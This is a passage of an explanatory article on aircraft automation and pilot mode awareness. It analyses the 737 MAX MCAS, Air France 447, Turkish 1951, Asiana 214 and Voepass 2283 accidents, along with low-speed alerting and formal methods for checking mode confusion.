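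The FAA's A380 conditions prohibit this kind of outcome, in which a sensor failure limits a quantity so severely that the pilot can no longer manoeuvre safely. But to comply, engineers must anticipate the failures that could cause it, including two sensors freezing at a plausible value.

Ten months before the Lufthansa incident, an anonymous member of the public raised a related concern about the A350's high-speed limit, asking whether pilots could counteract the controls if the system malfunctioned. The FAA made no change, replying that other regulations covered such failures.

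### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX also used a measured angle of attack to move the controls without a command from the pilot. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at high angles of attack they made the control column feel too light. MCAS compensated by trimming the nose down. Boeing did not describe it as stall protection, and the 737 does not have full fly-by-wire controls.

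MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. In the original design, it went through the following steps:

1. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two vanes.
2. If the angle was too high, it moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5°, which took about nine seconds.
3. If the pilot used the electric trim switch on the control column, it stopped.
4. If the angle still read too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, it started again.

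On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. Boeing disabled this cutout for MCAS because the system had to work in manoeuvres where the pilot was pulling back on the column. Two full activations without correction would have moved the stabiliser 5°, enough to make the aircraft very hard to control.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement left vane that read about 21° too high. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began trimming. The captain countered it more than 20 times with his trim switch. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

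The crew on the same aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault. They disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and completed the flight.

After the Lion Air accident, Boeing told pilots to use those switches. On 10 March 2019, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75° soon after take-off. The crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying very fast, with the engines still at take-off thrust. The air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

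The NTSB criticised Boeing for testing pilots' responses to unintended MCAS activation without including the other effects of a failed vane. In both accidents, the stick shaker was running and the crew had conflicting airspeed and altitude displays. The crews had to discover the trim problem before they could deal with it, and Boeing's test did not measure whether pilots could do that.

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 with revised software. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes and does not activate if they differ by 5.5° or more. It activates once for each high-angle event, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the column.

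When two vanes disagree, their readings alone do not show which one is right. EASA pressed for a third source, and in December 2022 the US Congress required one by law. Boeing must add a system that estimates the angle of attack from other data and compares the estimate with the vanes' readings. It must also add a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The MAX 10 must have both from the start, and airlines have three years from its certification to add them to MAX aircraft already in service. At the beginning of 2026, the FAA had not certified the MAX 10, so the three years had not begun.

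### Air France flight 447

The redesigned MCAS switches itself off when its sensors disagree. This keeps it from acting on a false reading, but it also leaves the pilot without its protection, possibly when the pilot needs it.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and the three airspeeds no longer agreed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the controls changed to a form of alternate law with no angle-of-attack protection. The vanes that measure angle of attack still worked, but the protection also depended on the Mach number, which the computers calculated using measurements from the blocked tubes.

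The aircraft was in steady flight and would have stayed there if the pilots had kept roughly the same pitch and thrust. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up and climbed to nearly 38,000 feet. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The controls were still trimming automatically and moved the stabiliser from 3° to 13° nose-up, which helped to hold the nose up, as on the 737 at Bournemouth.

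Valid airspeeds returned within about a minute of the first fault, but the pilot kept pulling back for most of the descent, and the angle of attack passed 40°. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the stall warning. At times, lowering the nose made the readings valid again and brought the warning back, which made the correct action seem like a mistake. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

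France's investigation bureau, the BEA, thought the flight director might have contributed. Its command bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and at times, in vertical speed mode, they indicated nose-up inputs. A pilot following them would have been pursuing a climb rate the aircraft could not sustain.

One explanation for the crew's behaviour is that Airbus pilots had learned to trust that the aircraft would not stall, because holding the stick back is safe in normal law. But the other pilot read out the message about alternate law and the protections within seconds of the disconnection, so the crew had at least seen that something had changed. The recordings cannot show whether they understood which protections they had lost.

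After the accident, EASA required airlines to replace the type of pitot tube involved. This reduced the chance of losing all the airspeeds, but a crew that lost them would still lose the protection. Designers could in principle keep a cruder limit based on the vanes alone, set low enough to be safe at any likely Mach number. The Lufthansa incident shows the risk, since a limit set too low can push the nose down in normal flight.

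The 2017 working group disagreed about how much backup pilots should have when the protection fails. The majority wanted the loss of both the angle-of-attack limit and the stall warning to be extremely improbable. According to the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, they thought protected aircraft needed a stricter standard than conventional ones because their pilots expect the system to prevent a stall. Boeing and Dassault opposed this. Boeing proposed accepting a combined failure rate below one in 10 million hours if the aircraft's behaviour in a stall was not hazardous, arguing that good aerodynamics might be better than another warning. The Air France crew lost the protection but still had a working stall warning when the stall began, so the majority's standard would not have helped them on its own.

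## What pilots believe the modes are doing

Pilots who believe the automation is holding their speed have less reason to watch it themselves. One airliner in 2009 and another in 2013 slowed down on approach and crashed after the autothrottle changed to a mode that did not hold the selected speed. None of the three pilots in either cockpit reacted to the change.

Nadine Sarter, a human factors researcher at the University of Michigan, testified at the NTSB's hearing on the second accident that mode awareness means knowing the current and future state of the automation (AIN, *NTSB Probes Pilot's Use of Autothrottles in Asiana Crash*, 2013). A pilot without it may make a mode error, an action that suits the mode the pilot has in mind but not the active one.

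### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam from Istanbul with 135 people on board. The first officer, who was flying, had about 4,000 flying hours from the air force but was new to the airline, and this was his 17th training flight with passengers. The captain was instructing him, and a safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed. These details come from the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

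The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the echo of a radio signal. On this approach the left one read −8 feet but registered no fault. The first officer's autopilot used the right altimeter, which was correct. The autothrottle used the left one, and would have switched to the right one only if the left had registered a fault.

The false reading set off the landing gear warning several times on the way down, and both the captain and the safety pilot remarked on the altimeter. They could not have learned from their manuals or training that the false reading also affected the engines.

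Just before a normal touchdown, the 737's autothrottle reduces thrust to idle in a mode called "retard flare", which appears on the pilots' displays as RETARD. The mode activates when four conditions are true at once.

| Condition | Normal touchdown | Flight 1951, altitude hold at 2,000 ft | Flight 1951, after selecting vertical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio height below 27 ft | Yes | Yes (false reading) | Yes (false reading) |
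| Flaps beyond 12.5° | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autothrottle in a speed mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autopilot not capturing or holding a selected altitude | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Idle thrust | Thrust holds the speed | Idle thrust |

At 2,000 feet, only altitude hold kept the engines from going to idle. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft onto final approach 5.5 nautical miles from the runway. At that height it should have been at least 6.2 nautical miles out, so it was above the glide path. To descend to it, the crew selected vertical speed mode and a descent of 1,400 ft/min. Selecting that mode normally makes the autothrottle hold the speed, but this time it satisfied the fourth condition, and the thrust levers moved back to idle.

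For about a minute, the crew would have expected idle thrust, because the aircraft had to descend to the glide path and slow down, first to 160 knots and then to 144 for landing. It reached the path at about 1,300 feet, and the autopilot then held the path by raising the nose, as on the 737 at Bournemouth. The speed fell below 144 knots at about 750 feet and dropped another 37 knots in the next 24 seconds. By the energy equation, drag exceeded thrust by about 13% of the aircraft's weight over those 24 seconds, and a 3° descent offsets only about 5%.

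During those 24 seconds, the pilots worked through the landing checklist. At 126 knots, the frame of the airspeed indication changed colour and flashed, but nobody responded. The airline's procedures required them to abandon the approach if they were not fully set up for landing by 1,000 feet, and they were not. The Board thought the captain had probably not seen continuing the approach as a threat.

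The stick shaker activated at 460 feet and 107 knots. The first officer immediately pushed the control column and the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over, which probably interrupted him. In retard flare mode, a pilot can push the levers forward, but the autothrottle pulls them back once the pressure stops, as it did here. One of the pilots then disconnected the autothrottle with the levers still at idle, and nobody selected full thrust until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled about 350 feet above the ground. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

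No one can know what the pilots thought the autothrottle was doing. But the Board found that, until the speed fell below 144 knots, their only indication that the autothrottle would not hold the selected speed was the word RETARD, which pilots normally see just before landing.

Boeing knew this could happen. In 2004, its safety review board discussed two flights on which a false radio height had triggered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded, partly from simulator tests, that this was not a safety problem because pilots had enough warning to intervene. The Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should have told airlines and pilots. It also found that pilots seldom reported such faults. Crews had experienced two similar incidents shortly before the accident and reported neither, because they could not reproduce the fault on the ground. None of the 550 safety reports that Turkish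 Airlines pilots filed in 2008 mentioned the altimeters or an unexpected RETARD.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 from Seoul was making a visual approach to San Francisco with 307 people on board. The pilot flying was a trainee captain gaining experience on the 777. The captain beside him knew the aircraft well but was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot was observing. According to *Operational Factors*, a presentation by NTSB investigators, it was the trainee's first visual approach outside a simulator without a glide slope signal, and he felt "stressed" about it.

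The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains how the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed:

1. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the 3° glide path. The trainee selected flight level change mode to descend faster.
2. In this mode, the autopilot climbs or descends to the selected altitude. As AIN's *Asiana 214* reports, that altitude was 3,000 feet, which was above the aircraft. The autopilot therefore began to climb.
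3. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This overrode the autothrottle, which changed to a mode called HOLD.
4. He then lowered the nose and the aircraft descended with the engines at idle.

In HOLD, the motors that move the thrust levers disengage, and thrust stays wherever the pilot puts it. None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD. The trainee had not announced that he was selecting flight level change mode, and the instructor was probably attending to the flaps at that moment.

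At 500 feet, the speed was 137 knots, exactly the intended approach speed, and the aircraft was only slightly above the glide path. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive, because the speed was passing through the right value and still falling. Better indications were the descent rate, which was about 1,200 ft/min when it should have been 700, and the thrust levers, which were at idle.

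Between 500 feet and 90 feet, the aircraft lost another 27 knots. At 90 feet the instructor called out "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward, but it was too late to climb away. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. On the 777, the autothrottle resets to its speed mode when the autopilot and both flight directors are off. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both flight directors off for a visual approach and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. This crew did roughly that, but the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots. The 777 manuals did not mention this use of the switches.

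The trainee told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to Jacobsen in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. He had some reason to think so, because the 777's autothrottle can engage itself and add thrust if the aircraft gets too slow. Informa Markets reports that he had seen this "wake-up" demonstrated in a simulator. The feature works even if the pilot has disconnected the autothrottle, but not if the autothrottle is still connected and in HOLD after flight level change mode. If he had switched the autothrottle off instead of overriding it, it would probably have come back on and added thrust.

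The NTSB said the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the automation, meaning that he misunderstood how it worked. People better placed to understand it had similar gaps. FlightGlobal quotes NTSB member Robert Sumwalt as saying that an FAA test pilot on the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, had not understood the feature either. The head of training at a large 777 operator did not think it was widely known. An instructor had called the behaviour an "anomaly", but Sumwalt pointed out that Boeing had designed it that way. According to AOPA, Sumwalt told the NTSB's meeting that the manuals contained the information in pieces, but "it wasn't clearly presented to this pilot".

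The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the accident was the crew's handling of the approach, including the trainee's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed. It also found that the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described poorly, contributed to the accident.

### The same digits in two modes

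Both crews had changed modes without realising what would happen. An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether pilots would notice a wrong mode that made the aircraft descend much too steeply.

The experiment grew out of the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992. The aircraft should have descended at an angle of about 3.3°, but it descended at about 3,300 ft/min and hit high ground. A320 pilots used one knob and one display window for both flight path angle and vertical speed, and switched between them with a push-button. The window showed only two digits, so a descent of 3.2° and a descent of 3,200 ft/min both appeared as −32. At 140 knots, a 3.2° path requires a descent of only about 800 ft/min, so using vertical speed mode by mistake makes the descent four times as fast.

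Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, recreated this in a simulator with 12 airline pilots, who averaged 9,800 flight hours. They told the pilots that the experiment was testing a head-up display. The pilots called out the settings they wanted, and an experimenter entered them. After three normal approaches, the experimenter entered a descent rate of 3,200 ft/min instead of a descent angle of 3.2°. The main instrument display showed the active mode as usual.

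| What the pilot did | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Noticed the wrong mode at once and had it corrected | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 1,500 ft | 1 |
| Took manual control about 500 ft above the ground, after losing about 2,800 ft | 6 |
| Took no action before hitting the ground | 4 |

Those who took control at 500 feet would probably have crashed, since a descent of 3,200 ft/min covers 500 feet in about nine seconds. (The paper's summary gives this group as seven, which would make 13 pilots.)

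All 12 pilots noticed that something was wrong and were confused and concerned about the descent. Some asked for speed brakes. Others asked for a slightly shallower flight path angle, which was a mode error in Sarter's sense because the autopilot was not following an angle. Only the first pilot in the table identified the mode.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often this would happen in service. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, the experimenters deliberately drew their attention away from the mode display, and someone else made the wrong selection. The simulator also had no ground proximity warning, to match the Strasbourg aircraft. But real crews had made the same mistake themselves. Johnson and Pritchett describe approaches to Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 on which crews commanded a vertical speed when they meant an angle. Both recovered after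 descending well below the intended path.

### How widespread the gaps are

In 2001, a joint committee of the FAA and the aviation industry formed a working group to update the FAA's 1996 study of cockpit automation. The group published its final report in 2013. Rosenkrans (2010), in *Flight Path Management (Expanded Version)*, reports preliminary findings presented by Kathy Abbott, an FAA human factors specialist. The group studied 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 incidents reported by pilots, and observers' records from 9,165 normal flights.

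Abbott said that pilots had inadequate knowledge of the flight director, autopilot, autothrottle or navigation computer on about 42% of the flights selected for that part of the analysis. Rosenkrans does not explain how the group selected those flights, and investigators may look harder for gaps in knowledge after something has gone wrong. To find out how much these gaps contribute to accidents, researchers would need to know how common they are among crews who land safely. The group could make that comparison for errors in flying by hand, which it found on about 25% of the normal flights that observers watched and in slightly more than 60% of the accidents.

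In the 1990s, Sarter and David Woods gave the name "automation surprise" to cases where pilots could not work out what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, or why it had changed mode. *User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2021), a review of the field, describes an analysis that combined a survey of more than 5,000 pilots, 105 incident reports, and eye-tracking and interview data that Sarter, Randall Mumaw, Christopher Wickens and others had collected from pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

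The analysis found that pilots generally had the basic knowledge and skills to use the automation. They mostly made errors when they had to apply rules or reason about unfamiliar situations, and some lacked a complete mental model. The cockpit displays also gave a poor indication of the automation's goals. The Asiana trainee similarly knew how to select flight level change mode but not how it would behave when he overrode it.

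### Why the knowledge has gaps

Denis Javaux, who studied how pilots learn autopilot modes, proposed that they simplify the rules based on experience. If a condition is almost always true when a mode changes, pilots stop thinking of it as a condition and are left with a shorter rule that works nearly every time.

The retard flare mode is a good example. A pilot who makes 200 landings a year for 20 years may see RETARD appear 4,000 times, each time just above the runway. The full rule for when the mode engages has four conditions, one of which depends on a particular altimeter, but experience teaches the simpler rule that the engines go to idle at touchdown. Both rules fit all 4,000 landings, so experience gives the pilot no reason to remember the longer one.

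The 777's wake-up feature encourages the same kind of simplification. The rule "the autothrottle will protect the speed" is easy to remember and usually true, but it has an exception. A simulator session that demonstrates only the wake-up can leave a pilot more confident in the rule without teaching the exception.

The rules are harder to learn because the same action can have different effects in different contexts. Selecting flight level change mode starts a descent if the selected altitude is below the aircraft and a climb if it is above. On the 777, turning off one flight director leaves the autothrottle in HOLD, but turning off the second while the first is still off can change it to speed mode. Selecting vertical speed normally makes the autothrottle hold speed, but on the Turkish 737 it sent the engines to idle. Xu attributes part of the difficulty to the number of modes. For vertical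 navigation alone, a modern airliner may offer vertical speed, flight level change, flight path angle and two modes that follow the programmed route.

A pilot could make up for an incomplete mental model by watching the airspeed, but people watch a reliable system less closely, usually without harm. Xu cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation improved operators' performance and reduced their workload, but weakened their manual skills and situational awareness. Pilots benefit from the automation on every normal flight, and their weaker skills and awareness matter mainly when it stops doing what they expect.

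The NTSB named reliance on automation as one reason for the Asiana crew's poor monitoring, along with workload, fatigue and their expectations. Asiana's policy encouraged as much use of automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until they had descended to 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that with more practice flying the 777 by hand, the trainee would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power.

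### Checking a mode against a pilot's model

Engineers can look for some of these mismatches before an aircraft enters service. John Rushby and, separately, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed formal methods for doing this. Engineers write one simple model of the automation and another of what the pilot believes about it, then run both through the same sequence of events. A sequence that makes the models differ in an important way is a potential mode confusion.

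The 777's autothrottle makes a small example. Suppose the question is whether the automation will act if the speed gets too low. Leaving out most of the real system's detail, there are four machine states:

- SPEED: the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the speed, so the answer is yes.
- FLCH (flight level change): the autopilot is on and uses pitch to hold the speed, so the answer is yes.
- HOLD: the autopilot is off and thrust stays where the pilot left it, so the answer is no.
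- OFF: the autothrottle is disconnected but will engage itself, so the answer is yes.

The pilot's model has only two states, "on" and "off", and the answer is yes in both. The check starts in SPEED and applies the events one at a time. Steps 3a, 3b and 3c are alternatives that each follow step 2.

| Step | Event | Machine state | Pilot's model | Will the automation act? (machine / pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
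| 0 | Start | SPEED | On | Yes / yes |
| 1 | Select flight level change | FLCH | On | Yes / yes |
| 2 | Disconnect the autopilot and pull the thrust levers to idle | HOLD | On | **No / yes** |
| 3a | Switch the flight directors off, but never both at once | HOLD | On | **No / yes** |
| 3b | Have both flight directors off at once | SPEED | On | Yes / yes |
| 3c | Disconnect the autothrottle | OFF | Off | Yes / yes |

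The models differ after step 2, as happened on flight 214. The search also finds the two ways out, but the pilot has no reason to use either because, according to his model, nothing is wrong.

Four machine states and two beliefs make at most eight combinations, few enough to check by hand. A real system has far more, since just ten true-or-false conditions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, machine states. Rushby used a model checker, a program that searches every state a design can reach and reports the steps leading to a violation.

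Designers can also use the check to compare repairs. One repair is to add a third state, HOLD, to the pilot's model, in which the machine does not add thrust at low speed. The pilot's model then agrees with the machine's at every step, provided the pilot knows this exception, notices HOLD on the display and remembers what it means. Another repair is to change the machine so that it adds thrust at low speed in HOLD too. The pilot can then always expect added thrust at low speed without knowing the mode. Degani and Heymann treat this as a design problem of finding the simplest pilot's model and display that are still correct for the task.

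A formal check can find only mismatches that can occur in its models. Suppose an engineer had checked the Turkish 737's autothrottle against a model of a pilot who believed that RETARD appears only just above the runway. With an accurate altimeter, the two models would agree at every step, and the design would pass. They would disagree only if the engineer included a false altimeter reading, with no fault signal, as a possible event. After 2004, Boeing had two examples of that event. The check also depends on a realistic account of what pilots believe, which has to come from pilots, and it does not test whether they will look at the display in time.

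### Training or redesign

Xu's review puts training, manuals and procedures first because changing a cockpit takes a long time and does not help pilots of aircraft already flying. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), its letter to the FAA after the Asiana accident, also focuses more on training than design. Five of its recommendations concern what pilots learn about automation, including a demonstration of the circumstances in which the 777's autothrottle does not protect against low speed. One calls for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to help manufacturers make their automation more intuitive, and another calls for better low-energy alerts.

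The Asiana demonstration would correct a specific and dangerous belief with little effort. But instructors need to understand HOLD's behaviour to teach it, and at least one thought it was an anomaly. Javaux's explanation also suggests that pilots will gradually forget an exception learned in a simulator if they never meet it in flight, so they would need to practise it periodically.

Some behaviour may be too complicated to teach. After the Turkish accident, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing whether pilots should stop using the autothrottle on approach if a radio altimeter failed in flight. Boeing replied that a checklist was impractical because the crew would get no alert for this fault, and the right response might depend on which altimeter had failed and when Boeing had built the aircraft. Two 737s of the same model in one airline's fleet could behave differently. This is a reasonable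 objection to a checklist, but it is also a strong argument for redesign, because pilots cannot be expected to work out a response during an approach if the manufacturer cannot write one that covers the possible cases.

Asiana wanted Boeing to change the 777, arguing that the autothrottle should have kept the aircraft at a safe speed after the pilot put it in HOLD. Claims Journal (2014) reports that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing's representatives told the NTSB's hearing that pilots are ultimately responsible for a safe landing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*, Boeing's chief engineer for flight decks said that no flight parameters were more critical than glide path and airspeed. He was right that the crew should have been watching both, but pilots can be responsible for monitoring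 speed even if the manufacturer also changes a design that makes them less likely to do it.

HOLD exists so that pilots can change thrust temporarily by moving the levers. On older Boeing aircraft, they had to disconnect the autothrottle to do this, according to Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident. A redesign could keep this convenience and still add thrust when the speed gets too low. It would have to be designed carefully for flight near the ground, where a pilot about to land wants the engines at idle. An exception for landing would give pilots one more rule to learn.

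The A320's display was easier to fix. A modification made the window show vertical speed as four digits, so that −3200 no longer looked like −3.2. A pilot can still select the wrong mode, but anyone who reads the number can now see the mistake without having to remember which mode is active.

The FAA and industry working group wanted pilots to concentrate less on managing modes and more on the aircraft's path and energy. A pilot who reliably checks the airspeed does not need to know every exception in the autothrottle's logic. At the 2010 safety seminar in Milan that Rosenkrans covered, David McKenney, a United Airlines captain who co-chaired the group, said that almost all the stall events he was discussing had happened on an instrument approach with the autopilot and autothrottle engaged. Very few pilots, if any, had practised a stall in that situation. Such practice would help a crew like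 Turkish 1951's, who lost the first seconds after the warning partly because the autothrottle was still engaged.

Even so, depending on monitoring alone would be unwise. The Turkish and Asiana crews each had a third pilot, and on the Turkish flight his job was to notice what the others missed. If an exception switches off speed protection, the better remedy is to remove it and to train pilots on the aircraft that still have it. The BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 that lost speed on approach to Paris in July 2012 without the crew noticing. Its flight controls limited the angle of attack, and the incident caused no damage.

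## Warnings and displays that show how close the limit is

Crews of aircraft without an angle-of-attack limit like the Air France A321's depend much more on warnings, which typically come in stages as the speed falls:

1. The airspeed display marks the speeds to avoid. On a speed tape, a vertical scale that moves past a pointer, coloured bands show where the speed is too low for normal manoeuvring and where the stall warning will activate.
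2. A low-speed alert adds a light, a message or a sound. On Bering Air flight 445, it also disconnected the autopilot.
3. The stick shaker activates as the angle of attack nears the stall.
4. On some aircraft, a stick pusher then moves the column forward to lower the nose.

### More time or fewer false alarms

The time an alert gives the crew before a stall equals its margin above the stalling speed divided by the rate at which the aircraft is slowing. The table uses rates from three flights. Voepass flight 2283 was losing about 10 knots a minute shortly before it crashed in Brazil in 2024, while Turkish Airlines flight 1951 and the Boeing 757 at Goa slowed faster.

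| Margin when the alert activates | Voepass (10 knots a minute) | Turkish (37 knots in 24 seconds) | Goa (2 knots a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 knots | 30 s | 3 s | 2.5 s |
| 10 knots | 60 s | 6 s | 5 s |
| 20 knots | 120 s | 13 s | 10 s |
| 30 knots | 180 s | 19 s | 15 s |

Before the aircraft reaches the limit, the crew have to notice the alert, understand it and act, and the aircraft has to respond. On the Turkish flight, nobody selected full thrust until nine seconds after the stick shaker activated. At the rate that aircraft had been slowing, it would lose 14 knots in nine seconds.

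A low-speed alert that activates at a higher speed gives crews more time to respond, but aircraft also slow down for harmless reasons, such as gusts. Suppose 10 of an airline's 100,000 flights are heading for a stall. An alert that catches all 10 but also activates on 1% of the others produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 is genuine. A lower threshold might cut the false alarms to 10, so that half the alerts are genuine, but the crews heading for a stall would have less time to respond.

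### The ATR performance monitor

Measuring something more specific than speed can give earlier alerts with fewer false alarms. ATR, a European turboprop manufacturer, has a system that monitors for the drag caused by ice. Brazil's accident investigation centre, CENIPA, describes the system in its July 2026 final report on the Voepass accident.

The pilots enter the take-off weight, and the computer subtracts fuel as the engines burn it. The computer estimates the aircraft's drag from flight and engine data and compares it with the drag expected in those conditions. An alert requires both extra drag and low speed, so reducing power alone should not trigger one.

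| Alert | Trigger | What the crew get | What the procedure requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUISE SPEED LOW | 10% extra drag and 10 knots below the expected speed | Blue light | Monitor the ice and the speed |
| DEGRADED PERF | 22% extra drag and 20 knots below, or 28% and 15 knots | Steady amber light, master caution light, one chime | Stay at least 10 knots above the red bug and change the flight path |
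| INCREASE SPEED | 22% extra drag and no more than 10 knots above the red bug | Flashing amber light, master caution light, one chime | Accelerate to 30 knots above the red bug and follow the severe icing procedure |
| Stall warning | Angle of attack of 11.2° (cruise, in icing) | Shaking columns, a cricket sound, master warning light | Push forward, add power, extend some flap, level the wings |
| Stick pusher | Angle of attack of 15.3° (cruise, in icing) | Left column moves forward | Do not resist |

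The red bug is a marker that the pilots set on the airspeed dial before each flight. It shows the minimum manoeuvring speed in icing with the flaps up and a bank of no more than 15°.

ATR developed the monitor because some crews had missed the signs of severe icing. In 2005, the French aviation authority reported that other crews had recognised the ice and deliberately carried on. The authority knew of no case in which the crew could not have followed the procedures. EASA made the monitor compulsory on ATR aircraft in 2009.

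### Voepass flight 2283

On 9 August 2024, a Voepass ATR 72 left Cascavel for Guarulhos, near São Paulo, with 58 passengers and four crew. The first officer had over 3,500 hours on the type and the captain about 670, according to CENIPA's *Preliminary Report*.

The aircraft had a fault in the de-icing boots on its right wing. Its computers had registered the fault on each of the previous three flights, but no crew had entered it in the technical log. CENIPA found that the airline informally pressured captains not to record faults that could ground an aircraft.

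The same two pilots had dealt with the fault that morning on the way to Cascavel. Near 16,000 feet, their speed fell to 161 knots, 6 knots below the red-bug speed for the aircraft's weight, and both amber alerts came on. They asked for a lower altitude and descended at 1,500 ft/min with the wings level. The speed recovered, and the alerts went out after about two and a half minutes.

For the return flight, the crew had a forecast of severe icing between 12,000 and 21,000 feet. Their planned altitude was 17,000 feet, the highest the aircraft could use with one of its two air-conditioning units not working.

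The ice detector activated as the crew climbed through about 13,000 feet. They switched on the de-icing boots, which registered a fault 39 seconds later, and switched them off. The procedure for this fault required them to leave the icing conditions. The first officer said they would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid ice, but the cockpit recorder picked up no reply from the captain, and they continued to 17,000 feet.

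The autopilot held the altitude and followed the programmed route. As ice added drag, the aircraft slowed, and the autopilot raised the nose to maintain lift. The engine and propeller settings did not change in the final part of the cruise.

| Time (UTC) | Alert | Airspeed (knots) | Knots below expected speed | Extra drag | What the crew were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:24:57 | CRUISE SPEED LOW | 194 | 12 | 13.3% | No recorded response |
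| 15:25:49 | CRUISE SPEED LOW | 196 | 10 | 13.6% | No recorded response |
| 15:34:46 | CRUISE SPEED LOW | 194 | 11 | 12.5% | No recorded response |
| 15:51:58 | CRUISE SPEED LOW | 189 | 15 | 15.5% | No recorded response |
| 15:54:12 | CRUISE SPEED LOW | 188 | 17 | 12.5% | No recorded response |
| 16:00:12 | CRUISE SPEED LOW | 196 | 11 | 12.9% | No recorded response |
| 16:01:42 | CRUISE SPEED LOW | 194 | 14 | 16.8% | No recorded response |
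| 16:18:42 | CRUISE SPEED LOW | 191 | 15 | 16.5% | First officer ending a call to the airline's base, captain preparing the arrival |
| 16:19:28 | DEGRADED PERF | 185 | At least 20 | 27% | First officer telling air traffic control they were waiting to descend |
| 16:20:57 | INCREASE SPEED | 171 | 35 | 44% | Turning towards a new waypoint |

The electronic ice detector detected no ice for about 41 minutes of the cruise, although five of the CRUISE SPEED LOW alerts came in that period. The detector melts the ice on its sensor for seven seconds, then waits up to 60 seconds for more to form. CENIPA thought that ice might have built up on the airframe too slowly for the detector to register it.

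The crew switched the boots on again at 16:17:41, got another fault and switched them off. At 16:19:23, the controller told them to stay at 17,000 feet because of traffic below. DEGRADED PERF came on five seconds later, and the captain then briefed the first officer on the arrival. At 16:20:04, the first officer said there was a lot of ice and tried the boots once more. The captain said the boots weren't working. The first officer then read the descent checklist.

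At 16:20:33, the controller cleared the crew direct to a waypoint and said they could descend in two minutes. The autopilot began a right turn at 171 knots. In this mode, it banks up to 27°, but overshot to 32°.

Holding altitude in a bank takes more lift. To find the speed in straight flight that would demand the same lift coefficient, multiply the airspeed by the square root of the cosine of the bank angle:

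V(equivalent) = V√cos(bank)

At 171 knots, this gives 168 knots for a 15° bank, 161 for 27° and 157 for 32°. The overshoot alone reduced the margin by 4 knots, and the whole turn reduced it by about 14, as much as the earlier speed loss did in 80 seconds.

The INCREASE SPEED message came on eight seconds into the turn. It activates at 10 knots above the red bug. That is also the minimum speed for the autopilot's normal 27° bank, so the aircraft already had no speed margin for the turn it was making. The airframe began to shake four seconds later. The first officer mentioned ice again, and the crew selected more power. At 16:21:09, the stall warning activated and the autopilot disconnected.

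As on the Comair flight, the autopilot had been masking a roll, in this case by holding the ailerons to the right to maintain the bank. When it disengaged, the aircraft rolled left at about 40° per second, which moved the left wing down through the air and increased its angle of attack. The ATR's wingspan is 27 metres, so the left wingtip was moving down at about 9 m/s. At a true airspeed of roughly 110 m/s, that added nearly 5° to the angle of attack at the tip, when the wing was already at its stall warning angle. The left wing stalled, and the bank reached 52° to the left.

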